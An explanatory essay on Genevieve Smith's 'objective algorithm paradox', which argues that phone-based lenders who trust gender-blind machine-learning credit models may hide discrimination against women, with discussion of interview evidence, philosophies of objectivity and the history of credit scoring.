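# The Objective Algorithm Paradox: How Belief in Machine Objectivity Can Hide Discrimination Against Women in Lending

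## What the objective algorithm paradox claims

The objective algorithm paradox is the claim that lenders who believe machine learning is objective leave gender out of their models and their thinking, and that this hides and prolongs discrimination against women. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. The paradox's name comes from Genevieve Smith's *The Gendered Algorithm* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people who build, run and fund lending apps for low- and middle-income countries. Smith is a social scientist who founded the Responsible AI Initiative at Berkeley's AI research lab and now holds a fellowship in gender research at Stanford, according to her Stanford profile, *Genevieve Smith*.

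Suppose a market trader in Nairobi wants to borrow the equivalent of $20 until the end of the month. She has no credit history for a bank to assess. She downloads an app, lets it read data from her phone, and soon receives an offer or a refusal. The app never asks whether she is a woman. Its makers conclude that it cannot discriminate against women because it cannot tell which applicants are women.

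That conclusion has some basis. Women in poorer countries have long had trouble borrowing from banks, partly because they lack collateral and partly because loan officers have discriminated against them. Using software to assess applicants without a meeting takes the loan officer out of the decision. It also makes tiny loans worth assessing, because sending a person to investigate a $20 request would be unprofitable.

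### From phone data to a loan

The companies behind these apps are fintech lenders, which lend money or score borrowers for other lenders, mainly through software and automated decisions. Two of the largest, Branch and Tala, are based in California. According to Smith, by 2023 Branch had more than 4 million users and Tala more than 6 million, and together they had lent $3.3 billion. The loans are typically small and short-term, with high interest rates.

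The lender starts by gathering records of past borrowers and labeling each one by whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A lender with no records in a new market may create some by making small loans more or less at random and waiting to see who repays them. With each label, the lender stores the data it could collect from the borrower's phone. Smith lists mobile-money transactions, phone bills, text and call records, contacts, location, installed apps, the handset model, and whether people write their own names in lowercase. Information other than credit history is called alternative data.

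Engineers then turn the raw records into features, each a single measurable quantity such as the number of finance apps on a phone. An employee of one scoring company told Smith that customers with more than twelve such apps tend to be over twice as risky as customers with fewer than five, but did not explain why. A training program searches for the combination of features that best predicts the labels. The method can be as simple as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. It can also be an ensemble of many decision trees, which usually predicts better but is much harder to follow. Engineers tune the model on a separate batch of loans and test it on loans that were not used for training or tuning. Once the model is in use, it takes in the trader's features and returns a score. The lender applies its rules to that score, refusing her a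 loan if it is below a cut-off and otherwise setting an amount, an interest rate and a repayment date.

The score represents creditworthiness, the lender's judgement of whether a person can and will repay. The model's makers train it to predict or maximise a narrower outcome, called the target. In the simplest case the target is default, though some lenders aim at profit. People choose the target, which phone records to collect, and where to put the cut-off.

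A gender-blind model does not receive the applicant's gender, but it may still receive proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about gender. Income and type of employment are obvious candidates in a country where women earn less than men and more often work informally. As a warning, Smith cites a tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants. Amazon trained it on company records, and men held the company's top technical posts. The résumés had no field for gender, but the tool still marked women down, partly because it favoured verbs such as "executed" that male engineers used more often. Amazon could not repair the tool and dropped it.

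US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex, from disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The makers of the trader's app are more or less right that blindness to gender protects her from disparate treatment, unless somebody picked the proxies on purpose. But blindness is no defence against a charge of disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral. The lenders in Smith's study mostly do business outside the United States, under other laws, but the distinction is useful everywhere because a lender who says it doesn't discriminate and a critic who says it does may both be correct.

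### The argument, step by step

Smith's own statement of the paradox is brief. Developers who believe that machine learning is objective disregard gender and similar characteristics, and by doing so they "hide the gendered nature of algorithms" and keep discrimination going. She does not number the steps, but the chapter around that sentence supplies them:

1. Developers and managers believe that data are true and that machine learning is objective.
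2. They therefore leave gender out of the model and trust the result.
3. The data, the features and access to the app differ between women and men all the same. Research by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, put women in low- and middle-income countries at 20% less likely than men to use the internet on a phone in 2020, so men probably supply more of the records that the models learn from.
4. The model can then give women worse scores than their repayment warrants, or the lender can end up serving fewer of them, or lending them less.
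5. Nobody compares the results for women and men, because everyone already takes the model to be fair. Nothing comes along to correct the belief that started the process.

Smith builds on the familiar point that a model can pick up gender from other variables. She adds that the confidence in machine objectivity that led developers to leave gender out also keeps them from checking how women fare, so if leaving it out was a mistake, they don't notice.

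"Paradox" is a slightly misleading word because Smith describes a self-defeating effect, not a logical contradiction. All five statements in the list can be true together. A lender that drops gender to be fair to women loses its best means of noticing when it is unfair to them. If it never records gender, it cannot even work out its approval rate for women.

The argument describes a causal chain that may not hold in every case. A lender that believes machines are objective might still compare default rates for women and men once a year because an investor or a regulator insists on it. Phone data in a particular country might differ little by gender. A gender-blind model might even err in women's favour. The paradox is therefore best read as a tendency whose strength has to be measured for each lender, not as a result that follows from the meaning of "gender-blind".

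The word "discrimination" also covers two different problems in this argument, because Smith counts an AI system as biased if it is less accurate for some groups or if it reinforces existing inequality. A lending model could therefore discriminate by predicting more defaults among women than actually occur. It could also predict defaults accurately but carry wage inequality over into credit, by giving low scores to women whose low incomes make repayment harder. These two problems need different evidence. If a lender replies, correctly, that its scores are accurate, it has answered only the charge of error.

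Smith uses a second term, encoded gender norms, for the outcome in which models reproduce existing gender inequality because nobody examined how the data and the design reflect it. The paradox is her account of how people fail to see this outcome. She believes these people mean well, since none of those she interviewed expressed any wish to keep women at a disadvantage.

Smith recommends audits that compare a model's results across demographic groups, and close scrutiny of which features correlate with gender. She does not go as far as recommending that the model be given the applicant's gender. She is wary of separate models for women and men because they leave out non-binary applicants and might reward people for conforming to gender expectations. She also does not ask for equal numbers of loans, since lending to people who cannot repay would harm them.

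### What 25 interviews can establish

The evidence for the paradox consists of 25 semi-structured interviews, which follow a list of topics but let the interviewer pursue others that come up. Smith invited more than 160 people, mostly by email or LinkedIn, and held the interviews between August 2023 and early 2024. The 25 who agreed worked for, funded or did research with 18 companies. Twelve were company leaders outside data science, five combined leadership with data science, two were data scientists without a leadership role, and six were investors and research partners. Eighteen of the 25 were men. Fifteen were based in the United States, seven in India and other Asian countries, two in Europe and only one in Kenya, although Kenya is among the biggest markets for these apps. The chapter based on the interviews is called "Mindsets and Management", which was also the first title of the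 separate paper in which Smith published the argument.

Smith deliberately left out predatory lenders and telecom companies and concentrated on firms that aim to widen access to finance and have roots in Silicon Valley. Even among the interviewees outside the United States, most had American citizenship, employers, degrees or earlier jobs. The sample is therefore useful for learning how this group thinks, but it is weak evidence of how common their thinking is among lenders generally. Fewer than one in six of the people she approached agreed to an interview. Those who were willing to discuss fairness with a researcher on gender may well differ from those who ignored her message, and it is hard to guess in which direction.

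She also states openly that she expected from the start that these tools would reinforce the existing inequality between women and men. She sorted the transcripts by theme, taking some themes from theory and adding others, such as "women as better repayers", as they came up. This is ordinary practice in qualitative research, but it means the interviews are better as a source of the hypothesis than as a test of it.

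Interviews are among the best evidence of what developers believe. If a founder says that the company ignores gender because machines are impartial, no audit of the code could show that belief more directly. It is harder to establish whether the belief *caused* the company to ignore gender. Smith gives three reasons why lenders do not deal with gender: faith in objective machines, laws that forbid using gender in credit scoring, and a feeling that structural inequality is not a lender's job to fix. Only the first of these is the paradox. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of an American lending platform, explains that lending algorithms exclude gender and race to comply with fair lending law. An American lender with no opinion about objectivity would presumably build the same gender-blind model. To separate the explanations, researchers would need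 to compare lenders who face the same law but hold different beliefs, which Smith's interviews were not set up to do.

Some of her interviewees recognised that income and steady employment differ by gender but did not see this as a problem, because they thought a scoring tool does its job if those variables predict repayment. Belief in objectivity is not hiding the difference from these people. They consider it legitimate, so a critic would have to argue with them about fairness instead of pointing out something they had missed.

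The interviews cannot show what the models actually do. Smith asked the lenders for data on their borrowers, and some agreed to send it but never did. Her reports of gaps between women and men in borrowing and repayment therefore rest on what people told her, and she acknowledges that they may have been mistaken or may have made their companies look better than they were. She is somewhat reassured that people at different firms in the same country gave similar figures. This agreement is some evidence for the figures, but people in a small industry can also repeat what they hear from one another. Elsewhere in the thesis, she surveyed 342 users of one lender's app in Kenya and found that rural women were more likely than other users to have received no loan offer. The respondents had volunteered, so they may not resemble the lender's other customers, and a missing offer does not by itself show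 how the model weighed anyone's phone data.

Testing whether a gender-blind model misjudges women requires loan records. Coots and colleagues analyzed about 80,000 personal loans and found that the platform's model, which did not use gender, overestimated the risk of lending to women. This supports the middle of Smith's chain, but only for one company in a rich country. The study doesn't show what the platform's staff believed about their model or whether they had checked its accuracy for women, and Smith's interviews don't show how her lenders' models treat women. Neither study traces, within a single lender, how belief in a model's objectivity leads to a failure to check it.

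## What "objective" means and how credit scores came to be called objective

The people Smith interviewed used "objective" to praise several different things. An executive in India liked machine learning because it removes subjectivity, a co-founder said that data never lie, and the head of a scoring company said that software takes the prejudice out of lending. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, so someone who believes it is objective may be partly right.

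Philosophers and historians distinguish meanings of "objective" that people mix up in ordinary speech. Four of them matter for lending: following a fixed rule without personal discretion, agreeing with the facts, being free of values, and being open to criticism from many standpoints.

### Four meanings of one word

The modern sense of "objective" entered the dictionaries of the major European languages only around 1850, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. At about that time, scientists were taking up photography, self-registering instruments and the method of least squares, which fits a line to scattered measurements by a fixed formula. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the ideal behind these tools mechanical objectivity, which means replacing the observer's discretion with a routine. In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, Daston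 points out that this ideal is about suppressing the human tendency to judge, which is a separate matter from whether a theory fits the world.

A credit model can be almost completely objective in this sense. If the lender enters the Nairobi trader's phone data on Monday and again on Friday, it gets the same score. To demonstrate this objectivity, a lender would resubmit old applications and check its records for cases where staff had overridden the result. The test is easy to pass because any rule passes if it is applied consistently, even one that refuses everyone whose surname begins with K.

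The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic and no longer a matter for party politics. Politicians no longer decided the yearly increase, but it still depended on contestable assumptions made by the people who design the index, such as the assumption that if a consumer prefers one basket of goods to another, that basket is better for her.

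"Objective" can also mean true. In this sense, a credit score is objective if it matches the borrower's real risk, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe creditworthiness directly. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. They inferred temperature from the length of a column of mercury, but to check that inference they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be right. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between freezing and boiling. Hasok Chang found that investigators favoured air thermometers because these agreed best with one another. That agreement made them reliable but didn't prove that they measured the real temperature.

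Lenders are better placed to check their predictions, because they can see whether borrowers repay. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default and about 100 of them default, the model is well calibrated overall, meaning that predicted and actual risk agree. Suppose 750 of the borrowers are men and 250 are women, and that 90 men and 10 women default. The actual default rates are then 12% for men and 4% for women, so the model understates the men's risk and predicts two and a half times the women's actual risk. To show that its scores are accurate for women, a lender has to compare predictions with repayments separately by gender, as Coots and colleagues did for the American platform. It also needs some evidence about the people it refuses, who have no chance to repay. Some lenders make nearly random loans in new markets, which can provide this evidence.

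A machine that is free of values would be impartial in a stronger sense. Most philosophers of science accept that values influence which problems people study and how they use the results. They argue about the stages in between, when researchers gather evidence and decide what to accept. They tend to worry about moral, political and personal values, and to tolerate values such as simplicity and predictive accuracy, which are supposed to lead towards the truth. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that nobody can keep moral values out of the decision to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts it has to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

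A lender makes a decision of this kind when it chooses a cut-off. Suppose it earns $3 on a $20 loan that the borrower repays and loses the whole $20 if she defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable when 3 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 20 × *p*, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk is above 3/23, or about 13%. The cut-off changes if the lender also counts benefits or harms to borrowers, even though the model's estimate of *p* stays the same. Counting a $3 benefit to a borrower who repays raises the cut-off to 6/26, about 23%. Counting $10 of harm to a borrower who defaults, but not the benefit, lowers it to 3/33, about 9%.

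Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. An engineer might similarly say that the model only estimates *p* and that managers choose the cut-off. This defence works for the cut-off, but Heather Douglas has shown that values also affect earlier steps. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, so researchers had to decide how to classify the doubtful ones before they had any probability to report. Lenders also have to classify doubtful cases. A borrower who repays in full but three weeks late might count as a defaulter at one company and a good customer at another, and the model is trained on whichever label she gets.

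A credit model therefore can't be entirely free of values. Douglas proposes a more modest standard that a lender could meet, under which values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A lender would break this rule if it raised its estimate of women's risk because it preferred male customers, or lowered it because it wanted to help women. To show that it had followed the rule, the lender could publish its definition of default with the reasons for it, and report how much women's and men's scores change under a different definition.

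The remaining sense of objectivity applies to communities. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it lets criticism change it. She sets four conditions. Critics must have somewhere to make their case, such as peer review. They must share some standards with the people they criticise. Their criticism must change practice in the long run, and qualified people must have equal intellectual authority. No model can meet these conditions by itself, because they concern the lender and the people around it. Good evidence that a lender meets them would be that outsiders can see its results by gender, and that it has at some point dropped a feature or moved a cut-off because of what they found. Smith describes the lenders' algorithms as closed to outside evaluation. If that is right, they do not meet Longino's first condition, because critics have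 nowhere to make their case.

### The view from nowhere and its critics

Smith takes part of her theory from Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science who attacked "the view from nowhere". This is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's term for a conception of the world as it is, independent of anyone's perspective. The idea is attractive because such a conception could help settle disputes. People from northern England and from Mexico may disagree about whether yesterday was hot, but they can agree that it was 21°C. Examples like this can suggest that all knowledge could be as independent of perspective as a temperature reading, or even more so.

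Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, calls the claim to see from no particular position "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Every eye and instrument, she argues, picks up some things and misses others. Dogs have few cells for colour vision but a great deal of brain for smell. The famous pictures of the outer planets, which look like snapshots, were reassembled from digital signals and had their colours enhanced. Haraway still wants "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and she does not conclude that the pictures are false or that objectivity is a fraud. She thinks people get faithful accounts only from particular positions, with particular bodies and tools, and she calls what they learn there situated knowledges. Her argument is also about responsibility. When people say where they are looking from, others can ask what they cannot see from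 there, and claiming to see from nowhere rules that question out.

Phone data can give a partial view that people mistake for a complete one. A lender may estimate a woman's cash flow from the transactions on her phone, but Smith points out that important transactions may be missing if her husband manages the household's money. The lender can then badly misjudge what she can afford, even if every record on the phone is correct.

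The philosopher Sandra Harding's work helps explain why even careful engineers would miss this. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that when different researchers repeat an experiment, any values on which they differ show up as differences in their results, and the researchers can then remove those values, but repetition doesn't reveal the values they all share. If everyone on a team takes a steady salary as the mark of a reliable borrower, an engineer who checks a colleague's work will find nothing wrong with it.

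Harding therefore thinks that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak, whereas other critics had found it too strict. Under what she calls strong objectivity, inquirers examine themselves and their community as rigorously as they examine their subject, starting when they choose the problem and the concepts. She recommends starting from the lives of people at the margins, because those lives raise questions that don't occur to people at the centre. They don't supply the answers, and people who haven't lived them can still ask the questions. She points out that Hegel was not a slave but came to understand masters and slaves by starting from what slaves do. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) gives a cautious version of the underlying claim, that marginalised people may know some things better than privileged people do because of what they typically experience.

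Someone looking at the loan from the trader's position might ask why a formal job should matter for borrowing $20. Smith suspects that steady employment is relevant to a mortgage but not necessarily to a very small loan. A lender with repayment records could test this guess.

Critics have long suspected that situated knowledge leads to relativism. If all knowledge comes from a particular position, the lender has its view and the trader has hers, and it seems that neither can be wrong. Haraway replies that relativism repeats the god trick, since anyone who declares all positions equal is claiming to stand outside every one of them. Harding accepts as a sociological fact that people in different positions hold different beliefs, but she denies that those beliefs are equally true. The earth cannot be both flat and round, and in her view sexist and feminist accounts of society usually contradict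 each other just as directly. She also holds, contrary to relativism, that some positions are better places than others to begin an inquiry.

This clears Harding of relativism, but because she says that some starting points lead to less distorted results, she still needs a way to measure distortion that doesn't simply repeat one side's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises other doubts, such as whether gender has much to do with theories in physics and whether people without training should have as much authority as scientists. These doubts are less serious in lending. Credit is a social matter that gender could plausibly affect, and repayment records can settle many of the questions that a new standpoint raises, such as whether women default less often than the model predicted. But the records can't settle how much the harm to a wrongly refused borrower ought to count,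 so people can still disagree about whose view to take on that question.

Harding also considers a friendlier objection, that we could keep the ideal of neutrality and ask only for better methods, including methods for choosing problems. She answers that this would make well-tested beliefs look as if they had no social causes. A lender doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view it should examine its own ideas about who makes a good borrower.

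### Why institutions turn to numerical rules

Following a rule is the least demanding kind of objectivity, yet numbers carry a lot of authority. The historian Theodore Porter's explanation, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), is that institutions adopt numerical rules when other people distrust their judgement. Officials and professionals who are weak or exposed to political attack need a procedure that doesn't seem to depend on them, while those with secure standing can simply say what they think.

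American accounting is one of the cases in Porter's (1996) *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures alone never give investors enough information and often mislead them, and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and they set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything to them.

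The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, had a similar experience with cost-benefit analysis. A 1936 law allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs. Railroads and electricity companies, which objected to competition from public canals and dams, sent people to congressional hearings to question the engineers' sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. The worst fight was over the Kings River in California, where both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build a large dam. Under a presidential directive, the choice between the two agencies depended on the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau,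 and the dispute went on for more than a decade. Officials came to think that only uniform methods could prevent another fight like it.

The Kings River case also shows that following a method doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Both agencies used methods to produce their numbers, but at most one set could have been right. Uniform methods end the disagreement without necessarily making the answer more accurate. They also don't remove judgement. Porter writes that accountants make many "surreptitious acts of judgment" behind an appearance of routine computation.

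He concedes that where there is money there will be numbers, so his thesis about distrust is not needed to explain why a lender calculates. Cost is another obvious motive, especially for tiny loans. Distrust better explains why lenders let a calculation replace the loan officer's opinion and then recommend the calculation to the public as objective.

### From reputation to points

Credit scores replaced a very personal kind of judgement. According to Smith, the popular modern idea of creditworthiness developed in the United States, where anyone could in principle earn it by good character. Lenders elsewhere, such as in the United Kingdom, had paid more attention to wealth and family history. American lenders looked at the "three Cs": capital, capacity and character. Capital was what a person owned minus what they owed. Capacity covered age, employment, business experience and any record of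 success or failure. To judge character, lenders asked about work habits, private life and reputation in the neighbourhood. Lenders considered the whole assessment an art and admitted that it involved personal opinion.

Capital, capacity and character could each count against a woman even if the lender had nothing against women. A wife whose husband owned the house had little capital. A woman who had never held a paid job could show little capacity to repay. Judgments of a woman's character depended partly on what the neighbours thought a respectable woman should do.

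In the 1950s Bill Fair and Earl Isaac developed the credit score, which turned the judging of borrowers into a statistical calculation. For example, suppose that nine in ten past borrowers repaid, so the odds of repayment are 9 to 1, and that 60% of those who repaid had been in the same job for five years, against 30% of those who defaulted. The trait is twice as common among good payers, so an applicant who has it has odds of 18 to 1, or a default risk of about 5%. An applicant without it has odds of 9 × 40/70, or about 5 to 1, and a risk of about 16%. Each further trait multiplies the odds again. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the lender can give each trait a number of points on a scorecard, and a clerk only has to add them up and compare the total with a cut-off. The total is right only if the traits don't largely repeat the same information, and more elaborate statistical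 methods allow for the overlap.

Under credit scoring, a clerk who dislikes an applicant cannot take away her points, which helps a woman who would otherwise have faced a prejudiced clerk. But if she left work for three years to raise children, she loses the points for time in the job, however reliably she pays her bills, and the clerk can truthfully tell her that the same rule applies to everyone.

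By the 1970s lenders' treatment of women had become a political issue in the United States. Lenders commonly discounted a wife's earnings or demanded her husband's signature. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned lending discrimination by sex or marital status, and two years later it extended the ban to race, age and several other characteristics. Congress's distrust of lenders probably helps explain why scoring appealed to them afterwards, although Fair and Isaac had invented it long before. A lender accused of discrimination could now point to a formula, which is easier to defend than a loan officer's impression of an applicant.

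### What the law meant by a sound score

The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to put the Act into practice. The regulation defines a credit scoring system as one that "evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Some of these systems fall into a stricter category, "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." To qualify, a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the fairly recent past, designed to judge applicants in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, and validated by accepted statistical methods. The lender must also revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

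The category has one narrow use. The U.S. Code (2010) allows a lender with such a system to consider an applicant's age, provided that the system doesn't count old age against anyone. Regulation B defines an elderly applicant as one aged 62 or over. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a system that ignores age doesn't need to fit the category. A lender may also keep using a system that fails the tests, but the regulation then treats it as "judgmental", even if a computer makes every decision.

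The category did not let lenders use an applicant's sex. Illinois has its own rule on these systems, and the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Empirically Derived Credit Systems* states that age is the only protected characteristic the exemption covers. A lender could therefore have a statistically sound model that used age but not sex.

The tests cover rule-following and accuracy, but only for applicants in general in the case of accuracy. A lender could validate the model on all 1,000 borrowers in the earlier example, find that 100 defaulted as predicted, and never learn that the model had overstated the women's risk. The tests do not require freedom from values, since a lender must serve its own business interests to meet them. They also give borrowers and outside researchers no way to examine the system.

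Even so, the regulation gave lenders terms that treated judgement and statistics as opposites. The Federal Reserve used these terms in a 2007 report to Congress, which contrasts loan officers' subjective evaluations with empirically derived scoring. The report records the opinion that automation leaves fewer opportunities for bias, whether overt or inadvertent, and the opinion that some factors in scoring models may put protected groups at a disadvantage. Both can be true, because a lender can take away the loan officer's chance to discriminate and still use a rule that works against women.

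A score can follow its rule perfectly and still misstate women's risk, rest on a debatable cut-off and escape outside criticism. Its consistency can also make these failures harder to notice. If twenty loan officers see similar applicants and one turns away far more women than the rest, the difference stands out, much as Harding says that differences between observers expose their values. When the lender replaces all twenty with one model, it loses that comparison, and any mistake the model makes about women affects every woman who applies. The model is otherwise much easier to check than a loan officer, because an auditor can run thousands of old applications through it and see exactly what it would have decided. But someone has to order that audit, and a manager who assumes a consistent score is correct will see little reason to do so.

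## How developers' assumptions become choices in the model

Before a model can score anyone, its developers have to decide what a good borrower is, what to measure and what to leave out. Smith traces these decisions to two sets of ideas her interviewees shared. One is the American banking idea that a good borrower is both able and willing to repay. The other is Silicon Valley's trust in data and its preference for letting software find the patterns.

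### Ability and willingness

A trader in Nairobi is able to repay her loan if she has enough money on the day it falls due, and willing if she would hand that money over. Ability and willingness roughly correspond to the capacity and character that American lenders once judged from work history and reputation. A lending app has to infer both from the data on her phone.

Lenders judge a borrower's ability to repay by looking at income, how steady that income is, formal employment, and cash flow (the money coming in and going out over a period). Nobody can observe willingness to repay, so lenders infer it from habits and associations. They count finance apps, look for gambling apps, examine contacts, and sometimes use psychometric tests, questionnaires meant to measure traits such as honesty or self-control.

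Smith worries most about the measures of ability to repay. She cites figures that put up to 92% of working women in low-income countries in informal jobs, compared with 87% of men. That leaves as few as 8% of working women in formal jobs, against 13% of working men, so a model that rewards formal employment would reward working men more than one and a half times as often. Women who do no paid work widen the gap further. One interviewee in India thought housewives would probably find it harder to get larger loans, even though the company had no wish to discriminate against them. Measures of willingness to repay could favor women, since interviewees described them as the more reliable payers.

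Smith doubts that a formal job matters for borrowing $20, and a comparison with a mortgage shows why. A 25-year mortgage requires 300 monthly payments, which may each take a large part of the borrower's income, and a permanent job is some evidence that she will still have an income in ten years. If the trader pays $3 for her loan, she owes $23 after a month, or about 77 cents a day. The lender only needs to know whether her stall will bring in that much over the next thirty days, and her recent takings are probably better evidence of this than an employment contract. A formal job might still predict repayment of a tiny loan for other reasons, such as an employee being easier to trace.

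A start-up in Nairobi has come close to testing this argument. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes nine months of fieldwork among people who build credit scores in Kenya, including staff at the start-up, which it calls Moonshot. Moonshot's first model relied mainly on how much money had flowed through a customer's accounts in the previous six months. The team was sure that someone who moved 1.5 million shillings (about $12,000) would repay a loan of 500 shillings (about $4), but one of its data scientists recalled a repayment rate of only about 20%. He concluded that high income is often not the best predictor of repayment. People who move a lot of money don't much mind a small penalty, and people with loans from five or six lenders choose whom to pay first.

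This is one man's memory of one experiment. It doesn't break results down by gender, and it concerns cash flow, not employment. Still, a measure of ability that the team considered obvious failed on a tiny loan, which is the kind of failure Smith suspects.

Many lenders have already stopped asking for payslips. *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and a survey of 448 firms that do alternative credit scoring. It describes models that use alternative data in place of formal proof of income. This helps a trader who has no contract to show, but the preference for large and steady incomes may remain, because a model can also detect such incomes in transaction data.

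### Leaving it to the machine

The Silicon Valley ideas affect how lenders choose among the hundreds of features they can extract from a phone. The employee who told Smith about customers with more than twelve finance apps also said that people who take a lot of selfies tend to repay worse than people who take few. He suggested vanity as a possible reason, but said his company doesn't really try to explain its features. It lets the machine pick the variables with the highest information value, the lowest correlation with other variables and the greatest stability.

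In credit scoring, information value usually means a measure of how differently a trait is distributed among defaulters and repayers. Suppose that 20% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have more than twelve finance apps. The analyst subtracts the repayers' share from the defaulters' share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares. For customers with more than twelve apps, this gives (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.069. For everyone else, it gives (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90), or 0.012. The information value is the sum, 0.081. It would be zero if the trait were equally common among defaulters and repayers.

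This calculation does not depend on why the trait predicts default, or on whether women and men differ in it. If young women in some country took more selfies than other people, a model that marked customers down for selfies would mark down young women without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

The same trust in machines leads some lenders to make random loans in new markets. An advantage of these loans is that they produce repayment records for groups the lender had not lent to before. A bank that has lent only to salaried workers, for example, has no records of how market traders repay.

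Banking ideas and faith in machines can conflict. A banker who believes formal employment matters will put it in the model, whereas an automatic search through the results of loans made at random will give it little weight if it doesn't predict repayment. On a $20 loan, trusting the machine could therefore be better for women than trusting the banker. Smith treats both sets of ideas as sources of the problem, but faith in machines could correct some mistaken banking ideas.

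Making trial loans at random would not correct all of the developers' assumptions. People still decide which phone data to collect, how large the trial loans are and how long borrowers have to repay, and Smith notes that staff keep some discretion over the final list of features. Random loans also go only to people who have the app, who are more often men in Kenya and India.

The co-founder who said that data never lie also overlooked that lenders help produce the data. Smith, following the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, points out that a lender who considers a customer risky may charge her more interest or give her less time to repay. If she then defaults, the lender seems to have been right. The record of her default is accurate, but it doesn't show whether she would have repaid on the terms other customers got.

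### Leaving gender out in order to be fair

Most of Smith's interviewees either had not considered fairness when designing their models or reasoned that, since prejudice comes from people and not machines, they could make a model fair by keeping human categories out of it. The co-founder in India said that the company collects no information on gender, religion or race. A manager in East Africa said that all applicants start out equal because the scoring doesn't use gender. The man who talked about selfies said that his company doesn't consider fairness, since it doesn't know its customers' gender or ethnicity and so brings no bias into the model. He added that nobody outside the United States, or perhaps Britain, cares whether a model is fair.

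In the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Help Wanted*, Sonja Kelly recalls meeting the same confidence while interviewing for a separate report on algorithmic bias. An executive said that bias wasn't an issue in their organisation, and Kelly considered this the biggest red flag in all her interviews.

A lender can leave gender out of its model and still record it. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, companies in Kenya use gender, date of birth and nationality to verify customers' identities, and they can pay for access to a government population register. A Kenyan lender could therefore probably count how many women it approves without using gender in its model. A company that wants an impartial model doesn't have to avoid collecting gender altogether, so refusing to collect it is a separate choice.

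Several interviewees didn't think their models were really blind to gender. An American executive whose company lends in Asia said that a model "definitely" learns gender. An employee of an Indian lender wondered whether the tools were learning that men are better borrowers, "just like patriarchy". Another interviewee argued that there is no need to include gender because the model can infer it anyway.

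That argument undermines the claim that leaving gender out makes a model fair. If the model can reconstruct gender, gender can still affect the decision. Otherwise, including gender might raise or lower women's scores, and the lender doesn't know which. These interviewees don't believe that leaving gender out keeps it from influencing an algorithm, yet their companies leave it out like the others do.

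### Discrimination without ill will

Nobody Smith interviewed wanted to hold women back, so she needs an explanation that doesn't depend on bad intentions. She takes part of it from technofeminism, the sociologist Judy Wajcman's theory that technology is both a source and a consequence of relations between women and men. Men long dominated engineering and largely decided what machines should do, and those machines in turn affected how women and men live. Wajcman also argues that designers tend to treat men as the neutral case. Designers of a lending app might then assume that each customer has their own smartphone and lives on the money that passes through it. People who fit these assumptions get more credit, which can strengthen their existing position.

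Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist who writes about race and technology, uses the term default discrimination for what happens when designers ignore social divisions and their products carry those divisions forward. In lending, this would mean that a company can disadvantage women, even without meaning to, by building a product that doesn't account for the fact that they earn less and more often share a phone.

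Benjamin's other term, do-gooderness, describes products that promise to fix a social problem but reproduce it, because their makers define fairness narrowly. Smith heard such narrow definitions. One company leader said that every loan to customers such as day labourers and handcart pullers is fair. An employee of an organisation that funds lenders said that the tools are fair if they reach people whom banks neglect. Neither definition considers gender, so a company could meet both while lending three-quarters of its money to men.

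The lenders could reply that they are doing good. A woman whom no bank would serve may be better off with a small loan from an app, even if her brother gets a larger one. Do-gooderness is compatible with this, but it adds the psychological claim that people who are sure of their good purpose stop asking how they have shared out the benefits. This claim is hard to test from interviews, because a company that never compares its loans to women and men might be run by people too sure they are doing good to check, or it might be short of staff.

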